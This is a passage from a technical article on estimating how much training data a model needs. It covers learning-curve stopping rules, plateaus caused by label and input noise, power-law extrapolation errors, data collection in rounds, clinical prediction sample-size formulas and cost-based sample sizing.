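| Training examples | Error with an asymptote of 8% | Error with no asymptote | Difference (points) | Standard error with 1,000 test cases (points) |
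|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.0% | 27.0% | 0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 15.6% | 15.6% | 0 | 1.1 |
| 3,000 | 12.9% | 12.0% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 11.0% | 9.0% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 9.2% | 5.2% | 4.0 | 0.9 |

An analyst with 3,000 training examples and 1,000 test cases cannot tell these curves apart, because they differ by less than one standard error. Even with exact error rates at 100 and 1,000 training examples, separating the curves at 3,000 would take about 5,200 test cases. Going from 3,000 to 100,000 training examples would lower the error by 3.7 points on the first curve and 6.8 on the second. After that, the error on the first curve could fall by only another 1.2 points, while the error on the second could in principle fall to zero.

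### Stopping rules

In the 1990s, researchers met this problem in a different form. Their databases were too large to train on, and they wanted the smallest sample that would do about as well. John and Langley proposed in 1996 that such a sample should be "probably close enough", a condition that Satyanarayana (2014), in *Intelligent Sampling for Big Data Using Bootstrap Sampling and Chebyshev Inequality*, writes as

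Pr[ |acc(D) − acc(D_i)| ≥ ε ] ≤ δ

Here acc(D) is the accuracy after training on the whole database, and acc(D_i) is the accuracy after training on the sample. The analyst chooses ε, the gap that counts as too large, and δ, the acceptable chance of such a gap.

The comparison is with the accuracy from training on the whole database, not the accuracy that unlimited data would give. Ignoring chance variation, the example classifier needs about 4,900 examples to come within 1 percentage point of the accuracy it would reach with a full database of 10,000, but about 59,000 if the database holds a million. A sample may therefore be large enough for one database while its accuracy is still far from the asymptote.

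Finding acc(D) would mean training on the whole dataset, so practical methods look for a plateau instead. Progressive sampling, which Provost, Jensen and Oates introduced in 1999, trains on larger and larger samples. At each stage, the analyst trains on a few extra samples of about the current size, fits a straight line to the accuracies, and stops if the line's slope is close enough to zero.

The samples grow by a constant factor because fixed steps can take too many training runs. In Satyanarayana's example, a collection of web-page requests, the curve converges at 56,600 cases. Reaching that size in steps of 100 would take 566 runs. Doubling from 100 takes only 11, but it ends at 102,400 cases, 45,800 more than needed.

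The local slope test is weakest on gently falling curves. The example classifier's error falls by only 0.24 points between 9,000 and 11,000 examples, even though 3 points of excess error remain. Ordinary test noise would hide a drop that small. An analyst who stops whenever the slope is not significantly different from zero is more likely to stop too early with a smaller test set.

A simpler rule is to stop when the latest increase in data improves accuracy by less than a set amount, but the stopping point depends on the size of the increase. Suppose the analyst starts with 1,000 examples and stops when a step gains less than 0.5 points. For the example classifier, an analyst who added 1,000 examples at each step would stop at 5,000, with 4.0 points of excess error remaining. One who doubled the sample at each step would stop at 64,000, with 1.4 points remaining.

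Under a power law, the last gain shows how much excess error remains, provided that the exponent is known. If the last doubling lowered the error by G and left an excess of E, the excess before it was E·2^c. The gain is the difference, so

E = G/(2^c − 1)

| Exponent c | Remaining excess, as a multiple of the last doubling's gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.35 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 13.9 |

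With an exponent of 0.1, a doubling that gained only half a point would leave about 7 points still to remove.

More recent methods adapt the sampling to the results so far. Satyanarayana's method starts with a tenth of the database and estimates the variance of the accuracy by bootstrapping. It then decides how many cases to add using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an average can be far from its true value. Satyanarayana calls the strategy "myopic" because it looks only one step ahead. The method also assumes that the true gain on a plateau is zero, whereas under a power law the gain shrinks but never reaches zero.

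Bumps in the curve can also trigger an early stop. *Adaptive Scheduling for Adaptive Sampling in pos Taggers Construction* (2024) describes a method for building programs that label words with their parts of speech. The method chooses each new sample size from the shape of the curve so far. It focuses especially on regions where performance is temporarily inflated, since a later dip back to normal could look like the end of improvement.

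In *Adaptive sampling methods facilitate the determination of reliable dataset sizes for evidence-based modeling*, Breitenbach and Dandekar (2025) adapt the number of repeats instead. At each sample size, they draw at least two groups of random subsets and enlarge the groups until their means, medians and quartiles agree within a chosen tolerance. They then fit a power law with an asymptote. This makes the forecast repeatable, but it cannot correct for an unrepresentative data pool or the wrong formula. They also acknowledge that real curves need not improve steadily.

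They also include an optional check for the early plateau, where the model still predicts no better than chance. It compares the model with one trained on shuffled outputs and finds the smallest sample at which training on the real outputs gives significantly better predictions. A flat stretch below that size is not evidence that more data won't help.

The analyst can estimate how large the next gain might be instead of testing whether the slope is zero. In the earlier example with 1,000 shared test cases, doubling the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 cases lowers the error by 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.64. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 0.5 points to a fall of 2.0, so the results are consistent with no improvement and also with a gain of 2 points. The analyst should call the curve level only if the whole interval lies below the smallest gain worth having.

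### What a plateau can mean

A curve may flatten because nobody could predict the outcome any better, or because of something the analyst can change.

| What limits the error | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Train and tune other kinds of model on the same data | One of them does clearly better |
| The labels | Label or measure some test cases twice | The disagreements account for much of the remaining error |
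| The inputs | Add new measurements, or take the same ones more precisely | The error falls at the same sample size |
| Chance (a true ceiling) | Estimate the effect of chance separately | The error is close to that estimate, and the other checks bring no gain |

Failed checks are weaker evidence than successful ones. If five other models do no better, a sixth still might.

### The model as the limit

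Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020), in *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images*, compared linear, kernel and deep models on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion (clothing), and on brain scans from UK Biobank, a British health study. Both image collections have ten classes, so they also sorted the people in the scans into ten groups by age and sex. The table shows the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear model.

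| Task | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 8,000 examples | Gain per doubling, 100 to 1,000 (points) | Gain per doubling, 1,000 to 8,000 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 71.6% | 86.3% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Clothing | 69.3% | 79.6% | 83.9% | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Brain structure | 26.0% | 31.8% | 36.8% | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The linear model's accuracy on the digits had nearly levelled off. Training it on all 60,000 images raised its accuracy only to 91.3%. But a convolutional network, a design suited to images, reached 98.6% with 8,000 images, so the plateau near 91% was a limit of the linear model.

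On the brain scans, by contrast, accuracy kept rising at the same rate with each doubling of the training sample, and more complex models did no better. On single slices through the brain, convolutional networks scored 35% to 37% and logistic regression 36% to 38%.

Schulz and colleagues suspected that noise in the scans was hiding any complex patterns. To test this, they compressed each digit image to eight numbers and added random noise to them. With enough noise, kernel models lost their advantage over linear ones, and the curves no longer visibly flattened. A curve that is still rising may therefore level off at a low accuracy, because noise can slow learning as well as lower the limit.

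Later studies disagree about where brain-imaging curves flatten. *Individual characteristics outperform resting-state fMRI for the prediction of behavioral phenotypes* (2024) reports a plateau above about 2,000 participants. Its control predictions, of whether people had eaten fish the day before, stayed at chance at every sample size. By contrast, *From maps to models* (Sadil and Lindquist, 2026) found that models trained on 10,000 UK Biobank participants still did worse than models trained on the full sample.

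Schulz, Bzdok and colleagues (2024) report in *Performance reserves in brain-imaging-based phenotype prediction* that increasing the sample from 1,000 to a million participants would improve performance three- to ninefold, although accuracy would remain low. No imaging collection is that large, so this figure relies on extrapolation and on an accurate estimate of the asymptote.

### Noise in the labels

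Wrong test labels limit the measured accuracy even of a perfect model. Suppose a task has two classes and each test label is wrong with probability η, whatever the model predicts. A model with a true error of e then has a measured error of

η + (1 − 2η)·e

Labelling some cases twice gives an estimate of η. If two annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, they disagree on 2η(1 − η) of the cases. A disagreement rate of 9.5% would mean that each is wrong 5% of the time. The example classifier's asymptote of 8% would then correspond to a true error of 3.3%, and no model could have a measured error below 5%. This check misses any mistakes that both annotators make.

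Random mistakes in the training labels mostly slow learning. With enough examples, a suitable learner can still learn the correct label for each kind of case, as long as that label remains the most common one.

For numerical scores, the corresponding quantity is reliability, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between people rather than measurement noise. A model that predicted the stable part perfectly would explain only that share of the variance in the recorded scores. *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* (Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2024) reports a median reliability of 0.54 across 17 UK Biobank behavioural tests, so even a perfect model could typically explain only about half of the variance.

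Gell and colleagues also added noise to reliable test scores from 550 people and tried to predict them from brain scans. For overall cognitive ability, the share of variance explained fell from 0.23 at a reliability of 0.9 to 0.12 at about 0.6. The lower ceiling alone would have reduced it only to 0.15. The rest of the loss presumably came from training on noisier scores, and more participants could recover only that part.

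In a larger UK Biobank sample, researchers added noise to people's recorded ages. Predictions based on 652 participants explained slightly more of the variance when the reliability was 0.81 (0.15) than predictions based on 4,450 participants when it was 0.49 (0.14). Predictions of scores on three real cognitive tests, with reliabilities of 0.62 to 0.67, improved only slightly as the sample grew, and adding another 2,500 participants did not change this pattern.

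Label noise may explain some of the early plateaus in brain imaging, since behavioural scores contain more error than age and sex, which are recorded almost without error. It cannot explain all of them, because the study that found a plateau at 2,000 participants also found it for non-behavioural targets.

### Noise in the inputs

Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen in the brain, and researchers use it to estimate which regions are active together. Longer scans make these estimates more precise. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) measured how prediction accuracy depends on the number of participants, N, and the scan time per person, T.

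In one dataset, 14-minute scans of 200 people gave a correlation of 0.33 between predicted and actual cognitive scores. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised it to 0.45, while lengthening the scans to 58 minutes raised it to 0.40. A single learning curve at 14 minutes would not have shown the gain from longer scans.

Ooi and colleagues derived a formula for accuracy that has one term proportional to 1/N and another proportional to 1/(N·T). Across 76 traits in nine datasets, it explained an average of 89% of the variation in accuracy. For 20-minute scans, a logarithm of total scan time fitted equally well, but a logarithm has no upper limit, so it would eventually predict impossible correlations above 1.

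Both terms in the formula vanish as N grows, which implies that short scans slow the approach to the limit without lowering it. *Comparing and scaling fMRI features for brain-behavior prediction* found that short scans also lower the limit. With short scans, adding people eventually stopped improving predictions of cognition and sex, whereas longer scans allowed higher accuracy. This is plausible because a new person's scan is still noisy, however many other people the model has learned from.

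### Births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* applies several of these checks to a competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted births that happened) and recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted).

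The best model based on population registers scored 0.59 after training on about 4 million people. Its learning curve, measured up to 3 million people, rose only marginally beyond about 100,000. Training on a set as small as the competition's survey sample, which had 987 people with known outcomes, still gave a score of 0.50.

Other models did not exceed this plateau. A transformer trained on life histories and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57, and combining models did not help. The five best models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. However, the learning curve came from a single model with default settings, so a model made larger as the data increased might have improved more.

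The inputs were a clearer limit on performance. The survey data included whether people intended to have children, which the registers do not record. The best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76, but births were more common in the survey data, which raises F1. When the researchers matched the birth rates, the score fell to 0.63. Its 95% interval, 0.56 to 0.69, includes the register model's score.

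Comparing the survey and register models on the same people is more informative. The survey model had a mean squared error of 0.09, against 0.12 for the register model. Removing the questions about intentions lowered the best survey model's F1 from 0.76 to 0.65. More register records would not have supplied the information about intentions.

To estimate a true ceiling, the researchers simulated people whose births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance. Chance determined how quickly they conceived, whether the pregnancy ended in a live birth and whether contraception failed. A model given age, partnership and intentions scored 0.88 on the simulated register population when contraceptive failure caused 17% of births, and 0.96 when it caused 1%.

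Not all of the gap between 0.59 and this range can be closed. The simulation leaves out chance events in health, work and relationships, and assumes that nobody's intentions change during the three years, so the real ceiling is probably lower.

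## How to estimate the data needed for a target accuracy

An analyst can use a fitted learning curve in reverse, starting from a target error and working out how many examples should achieve it. Setting the power law equal to the target and solving for n gives

n = (b/(target − a))^(1/c)

For the example classifier, with a = 0.08, b = 1.2 and c = 0.4, reaching a target error of 10% (90% accuracy) takes about 27,900 training examples (60^2.5). No sample size can reduce the error to the asymptote of 8% or below.

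### Why small accuracy errors become large data errors

The estimated sample size depends on the gap between the target and the asymptote, which is only 2 percentage points here. If the asymptote is wrong by half a point, the gap changes by a quarter, and raising the gap to the power 1/c = 2.5 magnifies the change. The second column of the table keeps b and c fixed, while the last column adjusts them so that the curve still passes through the classifier's errors at 100 and 1,000 examples.

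| Asymptote | Examples for 10% error, b and c fixed | Examples for 10% error, b and c refitted |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 16,000 | 21,200 |
| 8.0% | 27,900 | 27,900 |
| 8.5% | 57,200 | 40,800 |
| 9.0% | 157,700 | 73,500 |
| 10.0% | never | never |

Refitting reduces the effect because a higher asymptote goes with a higher exponent. Even so, four curves that agree exactly at 100 and 1,000 examples lead to estimates of the data needed that differ by a factor of more than three.

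The slope of the learning curve determines how much an error in predicted accuracy changes the estimate of the data needed. The example classifier needs about 66 more examples to reduce its error by 0.2 points when it has 1,000, but about 7,000 more when it has 27,900. At the larger size, a forecast that is wrong by 0.2 points, which is excellent by most standards, puts the data requirement off by about a quarter.

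Choosing the wrong formula distorts the estimate even more. The rival formulas fitted earlier to this classifier's results between 100 and 1,000 examples give very different requirements for 10% error. The logarithm gives 3,100 examples and the power law without an asymptote gives 6,400, while the exponential levels off at 15% and never reaches 10%.

### Forecasts for gene-expression data

In *Estimating Dataset Size Requirements for Classifying DNA Microarray Data* (2003), Mukherjee, Tamayo and colleagues asked whether a small cancer study justified a larger one. Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, but most of the team's eight datasets had fewer than 80 tissue samples.

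In one study, researchers chose about ten training sizes and made 50 random splits into training and test samples at each. They also retrained the classifier many times on shuffled labels. If more than 5% of these shuffled-label classifiers did at least as well as the real classifier did on average, they dropped that training size, because a power law fitted to near-chance performance extrapolates badly. They then fitted one power law to the mean error at the remaining sizes, and two more to the 25th and 75th percentiles of the error across splits.

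The forecasts were checked by comparing each curve with the error from training on all but one of the samples and testing on the remaining one.

| Task | Predicted error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour or normal tissue, several organs | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Type of leukaemia | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Colon tumour or normal tissue | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Ovarian tumour or normal tissue | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Type of lymphoma | 4.7% | 4% |
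| Outcome of brain tumour treatment | 29.6% | 22% |
| Outcome of lymphoma treatment | 29.5% | 23% |
| Outcome of breast cancer treatment | 36.3% | 30% |

The forecasts were good for most tissue types but 6 to 8 points too pessimistic for treatment outcomes. On those three tasks, the classifier did not beat shuffled labels until it had 45 to 65 training samples, so nearly all the points in the fits came from sizes that the method should have excluded. The measured errors also have standard errors of 5 to 6 points because each task had only 58 to 78 patients. The misses are therefore weak evidence against the power law.

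Solving the published curves for n shows how much the required sample size depends on the difficulty of the task. For distinguishing tumour from normal tissue, the mean error curve is 0.0098 + 1.42·n^(-0.52), so reaching a 5% error takes about 950 samples. The two percentile curves give about 350 and 1,500. For predicting breast cancer outcomes, the fitted exponent is only 0.07, and reaching a 20% error would take about 360,000 patients. That estimate is too unreliable for planning a study because it is extrapolated from a dataset of 78 patients.

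Lin, Cao and colleagues (2020) later fitted the same power law to pilot data on single cells in *scClassify*. Its predictions had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the accuracy of classifiers trained on larger samples. However, a correlation can be high even if every prediction is several points too optimistic, so these correlations do not measure the error in the estimated number of cells required.

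Another option is to borrow information from other studies. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (Wang, Purucker and colleagues, 2026) presents a planning tool that starts from typical learning-curve parameters for each kind of task and adjusts them to a pilot study of 30 people. On 64 tasks, the tool predicted the full study's rank correlation with a mean error of 0.180, against 0.260 for an ordinary least-squares fit and 0.274 for assuming no change from the pilot. For a yes-or-no outcome, an error of 0.180 is still equivalent to 0.09 in AUC, the difference between 0.75 and 0.84. The tool's 80% intervals contained the true result 75% of the time.

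### Collecting images in rounds

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) measured the consequences of such errors for image classification, object detection and segmentation (labelling each pixel). They fitted power law, logarithmic, arctangent and algebraic root curves.

Reaching 67% accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, took about 900,000 training images. Formulas fitted to results from up to 600,000 images gave predicted accuracies at 900,000 that were off by 1 to 6 percentage points. Their estimates of the data needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000 images.

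The formula that predicted accuracy best was a poor guide to how much data to collect. When fitted to only a tenth of ImageNet, the arctangent had a typical accuracy error of 3 points, compared with 24 for the power law. But its estimate of the data needed was about 4.5 million images, five times the true requirement. A curve that flattens slightly too early can stay close to the true accuracies but reach a target near its ceiling only at a much larger sample size.

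The other three formulas usually underestimated the data needed. An underestimate is easier to correct than an overestimate, because a team can collect more images but cannot recover the money it spent labeling extra ones. Lucas and colleagues therefore simulated collection in rounds. A team starts with a tenth of the data, fits a formula, collects the estimated amount, retrains the model, and refits the formula with the new result included. It repeats this until it reaches the target or runs out of rounds.

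They also added a safety margin by raising the target accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they found the smallest increase that would have led the team to collect enough data for every target they tried, then applied it to the other datasets. In the running example, aiming for 9.5% error instead of 10% would raise the estimate from 27,900 to 57,200 examples, so even a small margin can double the data needed.

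The table shows the results for the power law. Each figure is the amount of data collected divided by the minimum needed, for the target where this ratio was lowest. A figure below 1 means the team missed at least one target.

| Task | One round | One round with margin | Five rounds | Five rounds with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 classification | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| ImageNet classification | 0.43 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
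| VOC object detection | 1.08 | 6.42 | 1.10 | 2.03 |
| BDD100K street-scene segmentation | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.94 | 1.48 |
| nuScenes overhead-view segmentation | 0.58 | 24.58 | 0.94 | 1.07 |

Collecting data in several rounds did the most to prevent large mistakes. A margin learned on small photographs led to collecting nearly 25 times as much driving data as needed in a single round, but only 7% too much over five rounds. On the VOC images, where the plain power law already collected enough, the margin made the estimate worse. The simulation took accuracies from a previously measured curve instead of retraining after each round, so it left out some of the noise in a real project.

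If only one round is possible, Lucas and colleagues suggest fitting eight formulas and using the smallest and largest estimates as a range. For image classification, the range contained the true requirement more than 80% of the time. But it can be very wide. For one detection task, it averaged 0.56 to 31 times the true requirement when the fit used a tenth of the data.

### Starting from a few examples per class

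Many projects now start from a network pretrained on a large image collection, so they get useful results with only five images per class. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) found in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* that the power law often fails at this scale. The error curve is bent at first on log-log axes and straightens only as the number of images grows.

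The piecewise power law models log error as a quadratic function of log n up to a switching point N, and as a straight line beyond it. The two parts meet with the same slope, which leaves four parameters to fit. Five small training sets contain little information about where the curve becomes straight, so a separate model predicts N from the learning curves of other datasets.

This reduced the average prediction error from 9.2 to 5.8 points across 16 classification datasets, and from 3.6 to 2.4 points across 10 detection datasets. With the bend placed at the best possible N, the classification error would have been 3.8 points, so misplacing the bend caused much of the remaining error.

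Better accuracy forecasts did not reliably give better estimates of how much data was needed. Jain and colleagues set the target as the accuracy reached with 90% of each dataset and allowed up to five rounds of collection. The table shows the surplus data as a multiple of the true requirement, so 1.0 means collecting twice as much as necessary.

| Dataset | Power law | Piecewise power law | Piecewise, with limited steps |
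|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC Aircraft | 38.8 | 69.6 | 1.0 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 1.7 | 89.3 | 0.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 8.4 | 15.5 | 0.2 |
| Textures | 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Satellite images | over 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Extra rounds do not help when the first estimate is far too high, because the team collects too much data in the first round. The last column adds a limit on each step, so that the team may collect only up to the size at which three standard deviations of the predicted accuracy reach 5 points. This limit did more than the new formula to prevent the worst results on aircraft, cars and cassava leaves.

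Jain and colleagues report that their full method reduced errors in data estimates by an average of 76% for classification and 91% for detection. Those averages exclude the power law's worst failures, on datasets where it overestimated the requirement by more than ten times.

The two image studies disagree about which standard formula is best. For CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, Lucas and colleagues report typical accuracy errors of 39 points for the power law and 8 for the arctangent. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with their own training settings and subsets, the errors were 0.9 points for the power law and 2.9 for the arctangent. How carefully a team trains the pilot models can therefore affect the error more than which formula it fits.

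### Chest X-rays and motion sensors

Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?*, estimated how many labelled cases a classifier needs to detect each of 21 chest X-ray findings with an AUC of 0.90. They compared three networks pretrained on medical images with ResNet-50, an older network pretrained on everyday photographs. They trained only a final layer and fitted a power law to results from small training sets.

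For pulmonary fibrosis, the estimate was 2,545 positive cases with ResNet-50 but only 8 with XraySigLIP, the best of the medical networks. For a lung mass, it was over a million with ResNet-50 and 53 with XraySigLIP. Each positive case came with five negative ones, so the total number of labels is six times as large.

The gap between networks is convincing, because the measured AUCs also differed widely (0.85 against 0.99 for fibrosis). The individual estimates are less reliable. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the estimate for XraySigLIP was 67 positive cases, yet its measured AUC with all the available training data was 0.81. For a dilated oesophagus, the estimate was 161 cases and the measured AUC was 0.82. The fitting procedure also required every asymptote to lie between 0.8 and 1.0, which makes the estimates too optimistic for any network whose true limit is below 0.8.

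Nechaev and colleagues found that forecasts of the final AUC improved quickly until the fit included 50 to 100 positive cases and only slowly after that. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (2026) applies a similar approach to active learning. On four medical image collections, the labelling strategy that looked best on curves fitted to the first 20% to 30% of the labels was also the best on the complete curves. Choosing the better strategy is easier than forecasting how many labels it needs, because an error common to all the curves does not change their order.

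For motion sensors in phones and wearable devices, Kruzel and Klein (2026), in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, recommend fitting a logarithmic curve. They cut recordings from six datasets into one-second windows, trained networks to recognise activities or the phone's position, and measured accuracy at ten evenly spaced training sizes. They define the "stability point" as the number of sizes after which the fitted curve stays close to the curve fitted to nearly all ten. On tasks with many classes, four of the six datasets reached this point, with a 5% tolerance, after about four sizes.

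This measures whether early and late fits agree, not whether the classifier has reached a target. The fits also provide evidence against a logarithmic curve. If accuracy rose by a constant amount with each doubling of the training set, the fitted slope would stay about the same as larger sizes were added. Instead, it usually fell. For PAMAP2, a dataset of 18 activities, the slope fell from 31.6 with two sizes to 10.2 with all ten. The two-size fit predicts 127% accuracy at 350,000 windows. It also predicts that 85% accuracy requires 93,000 windows, while the ten-size fit predicts 293,000.

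PAMAP2 also contains data from only nine people. Kruzel and Klein split windows rather than people between training and testing, so these curves estimate the value of longer recordings from the same people.

### Clinical prediction models have different targets

Medical statisticians usually choose a sample size to limit overfitting rather than to reach a target accuracy. A clinical prediction model gives each patient a probability, such as a 20% risk of a heart attack, and doctors need to be able to trust it. Overfitting makes these predicted risks too extreme.

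The usual measure is the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out correctly and below 1 when they are too close to 0% and 100%. If the slope is 0.8 and there is no other calibration error, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of about 85%, and a predicted risk of 10% to about 15%.

For decades, researchers relied on a rule of ten events per variable, where an event is a patient who has the outcome. Under this rule, a study with 10 candidate predictors needs at least 100 events. If a quarter of patients have the outcome, the study needs 400 patients in total. The number of variables should include every predictor the researchers tried, even those left out of the final model. *Preoperative Inflammatory Markers and Sonographic Free Peritoneal Fluid*, a study of appendicitis in children, had 27 events and three predictors in its final model, or 9 events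 per variable. Counting all six predictors it considered lowers the ratio to 4.5.

van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, point out that only one of three earlier simulation studies supported the rule. Their own simulations showed that the problems of small studies also depend on other factors, including the total number of patients. The rule also ignores how well the predictors work. Weak predictors need more data, because the noise in their estimated effects is larger relative to the effects themselves.

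Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in *Sample size formulae for developing a multivariable prediction model*, proposed calculating the minimum from the expected overfitting instead. *Integration of digital physicalomics and dual-fluid metabolomics flux ratios*, a study of diabetic kidney disease, gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes as

n = p / ((S − 1)·ln(1 − R²/S))

where p is the number of candidate parameters, S is the desired calibration slope (usually 0.9), and R² is the Cox-Snell R², a measure of how much the predictors explain. In *Development and validation of a screening model for lung cancer*, p was 22 and the assumed R² was 0.1, which gives 1,868 people. When R² is small, the formula is close to 9p/R² for S = 0.9, so halving the expected strength of the predictors roughly doubles the sample.

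The full method adds two criteria, and the minimum sample size is the largest of the three results. One limits the difference between R² in the study sample and in new patients. The other requires a precise estimate of the average risk. For the appendicitis study, the three criteria gave 71, 79 and 237 children. The study had 142, so it met the two criteria on overfitting but could not estimate the average risk precisely enough.

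None of these criteria sets a target accuracy, a difference that Christodoulou, van Smeden and colleagues (2021) show in *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models*, using data on ovarian cancer and coronary artery disease. They started with 100 patients and added 50 at a time. They stopped when, at two sample sizes in a row, the estimated calibration slope was at least 0.9 and the AUC in the study sample was no more than 0.02 above the corrected AUC. They repeated this procedure 500 times.

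| Method | Patients, ovarian cancer | Patients, coronary artery disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ten events per parameter | 215 | 276 |
| Formula of Riley and colleagues | 314 | 669 |
| Adaptive rule (median) | 450 | 850 |
| Adaptive rule, AUC difference of 0.01 at most (median) | 500 | 1,500 |

The ten-events rule gave a calibration slope of only about 0.8. The adaptive rule produced well-calibrated models for both diseases, but even with 3,000 patients, the AUC was about 0.9 for ovarian cancer but about 0.7 for coronary artery disease. A hospital that needed an AUC of 0.8 for coronary disease would have to find better predictors. A model can also rank patients well enough to meet an AUC target while predicting risks that are much too extreme.

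A sample size that meets the target accuracy on average may still produce a model that misses it in a particular study. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) criticises existing formulas for ignoring this variation. The alternative is to use an assurance criterion and choose the smallest n at which, say, 80% of possible training samples would produce a model that meets the target.

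*Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) introduces pmsims, a software package that estimates the required sample size by simulation. The user specifies the patients' characteristics, the type of model, the performance measure, the performance expected with a very large sample, and the acceptable shortfall from that performance. The program generates artificial datasets of different sizes, trains a model on each, and tests it on new artificial patients. It then uses a Gaussian process to estimate the learning curve between the tested sizes and finds the size at which the 20th percentile of performance reaches the minimum acceptable level.

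This avoids extrapolation, but only because the user supplies the asymptote. If that assumed large-sample performance is wrong, or real patients vary more than the simulated ones, the estimate will be wrong too.

Shamsutdinova and colleagues compared several methods of estimating sample size on three case studies. For logistic regression, the estimates ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients in the first case and from 1,000 to 15,000 in the other two. Other machine-learning models needed 5 to 10 times as many on average. Two simulation programs, pmsims and samplesizedev, gave different estimates for the same target, a calibration slope of 0.9 with assurance. In the first case, pmsims gave 3,510 patients and samplesizedev gave 940. Their estimates were closer in the second case (4,198 and 5,047) and the third (1,439 and 1,857).

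Missing data raise the requirement further. In one intensive-care example from *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026), the formula-based minimum of 2,836 patients gave median calibration slopes of 0.83 to 0.87, and fewer than 40% of the simulated models reached 0.9. In another example, doubling the minimum raised the share of models reaching 0.9 to above 70%, except when the analysts discarded incomplete records.

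### A procedure

For a target accuracy, these results favour a series of small commitments over one large forecast.

1. Choose the performance measure, the target and the test set before looking at any curve. Decide whether the target applies to the average model or to, say, 80% of possible training samples. If the model's probabilities matter, set a separate calibration target.
2. Run a pilot. Measure the error at five or more training sizes, tuning the model at each, and drop any size where it does no better than with shuffled labels.
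3. Fit a power law with an asymptote, a power law without one and at least one four-parameter formula. Weight the larger sizes more heavily, as Figueroa and colleagues do, and discard any formula that badly mispredicts the largest size when it is left out of the fit.
4. Solve each remaining formula for the target. Repeat this with resampled measurements, and report the smallest and largest answers. If some fits never reach the target, include that in the report.
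5. Collect towards the low end of the range, but no more than about four times the current sample in one step.
6. Retrain, retune, add the new measurement and refit. Stop when the model meets the target at two sizes in a row, since a single success may be luck. If every credible fit levels off short of the target, change the model, the inputs or the labels instead of collecting more.

In the running example, the curves fitted to a pilot of 1,000 examples disagree about how much data is needed for 10% error. The logarithm reaches it at 3,100 examples, and the exponential never does. Suppose the team collects 2,000 more examples. At 3,000, the logarithm predicts an error of 10.1% and the exponential 15.0%, while the true error is 12.9%. With 1,000 test cases, both predictions are about two standard errors or more from the truth, so the team would probably discard both curves. It would keep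 the power law without an asymptote, which predicts 12.0%. That curve reaches 10% at 6,400 examples, but the true error there would be about 11.6%. With that measurement added, a curve with an asymptote would fit better, and the estimate would move towards 27,900 examples.

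## How to choose a training-set size when data cost money

A target accuracy is often arbitrary. A team that can put a price on errors can instead collect data until one more example would cost more than the errors it would prevent.

### The cheapest sample size

Let V be the cost of an error rate of 100% over the model's working life. If a model will make 100,000 decisions and each mistake costs $10, V is $1,000,000. If each training example costs k, errors and data together cost

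cost(n) = V·(a + b·n^(-c)) + k·n

One more example at size n saves about V·b·c·n^(-c-1) in errors and costs k. The total is lowest where these two amounts are equal, which gives

n* = (V·b·c/k)^(1/(1+c))

For the example classifier (a = 0.08, b = 1.2, c = 0.4), with V = $1,000,000 and k = $1, n* is 480,000^(1/1.4), or about 11,400 examples.

| Training examples | Error | Cost of errors | Cost of data | Total |
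|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,850 | 13.0% | $129,800 | $2,850 | $132,700 |
| 5,700 | 11.8% | $117,700 | $5,700 | $123,400 |
| 11,400 | 10.9% | $108,600 | $11,400 | $120,000 |
| 22,800 | 10.2% | $101,700 | $22,800 | $124,500 |
| 45,600 | 9.6% | $96,400 | $45,600 | $142,000 |

Collecting half or twice the ideal amount of data raises the total cost by only 3% to 4%. When the total is at its minimum, the data always cost c times as much as the remaining excess error, here $11,400 against $28,600. A team that has spent far less on data than c times the cost of its remaining excess error has probably stopped too early.

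Doubling V or halving the price of an example multiplies n* by 2^(1/1.4), or only about 1.6, because each additional example prevents fewer errors than the last.

The asymptote does not appear in the formula, because the errors it represents cost the same however much data is used. It still affects n* through the fitted values of b and c. A curve through the classifier's errors at 100 and 1,000 examples gives an n* of 18,500 if its asymptote is zero and 9,200 if its asymptote is 10%. For a target error of 10%, the first curve requires 6,400 examples and the second never reaches the target. Choosing 18,500 examples when the true optimum is 11,400 would waste only about $2,100.

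### What the formula leaves out

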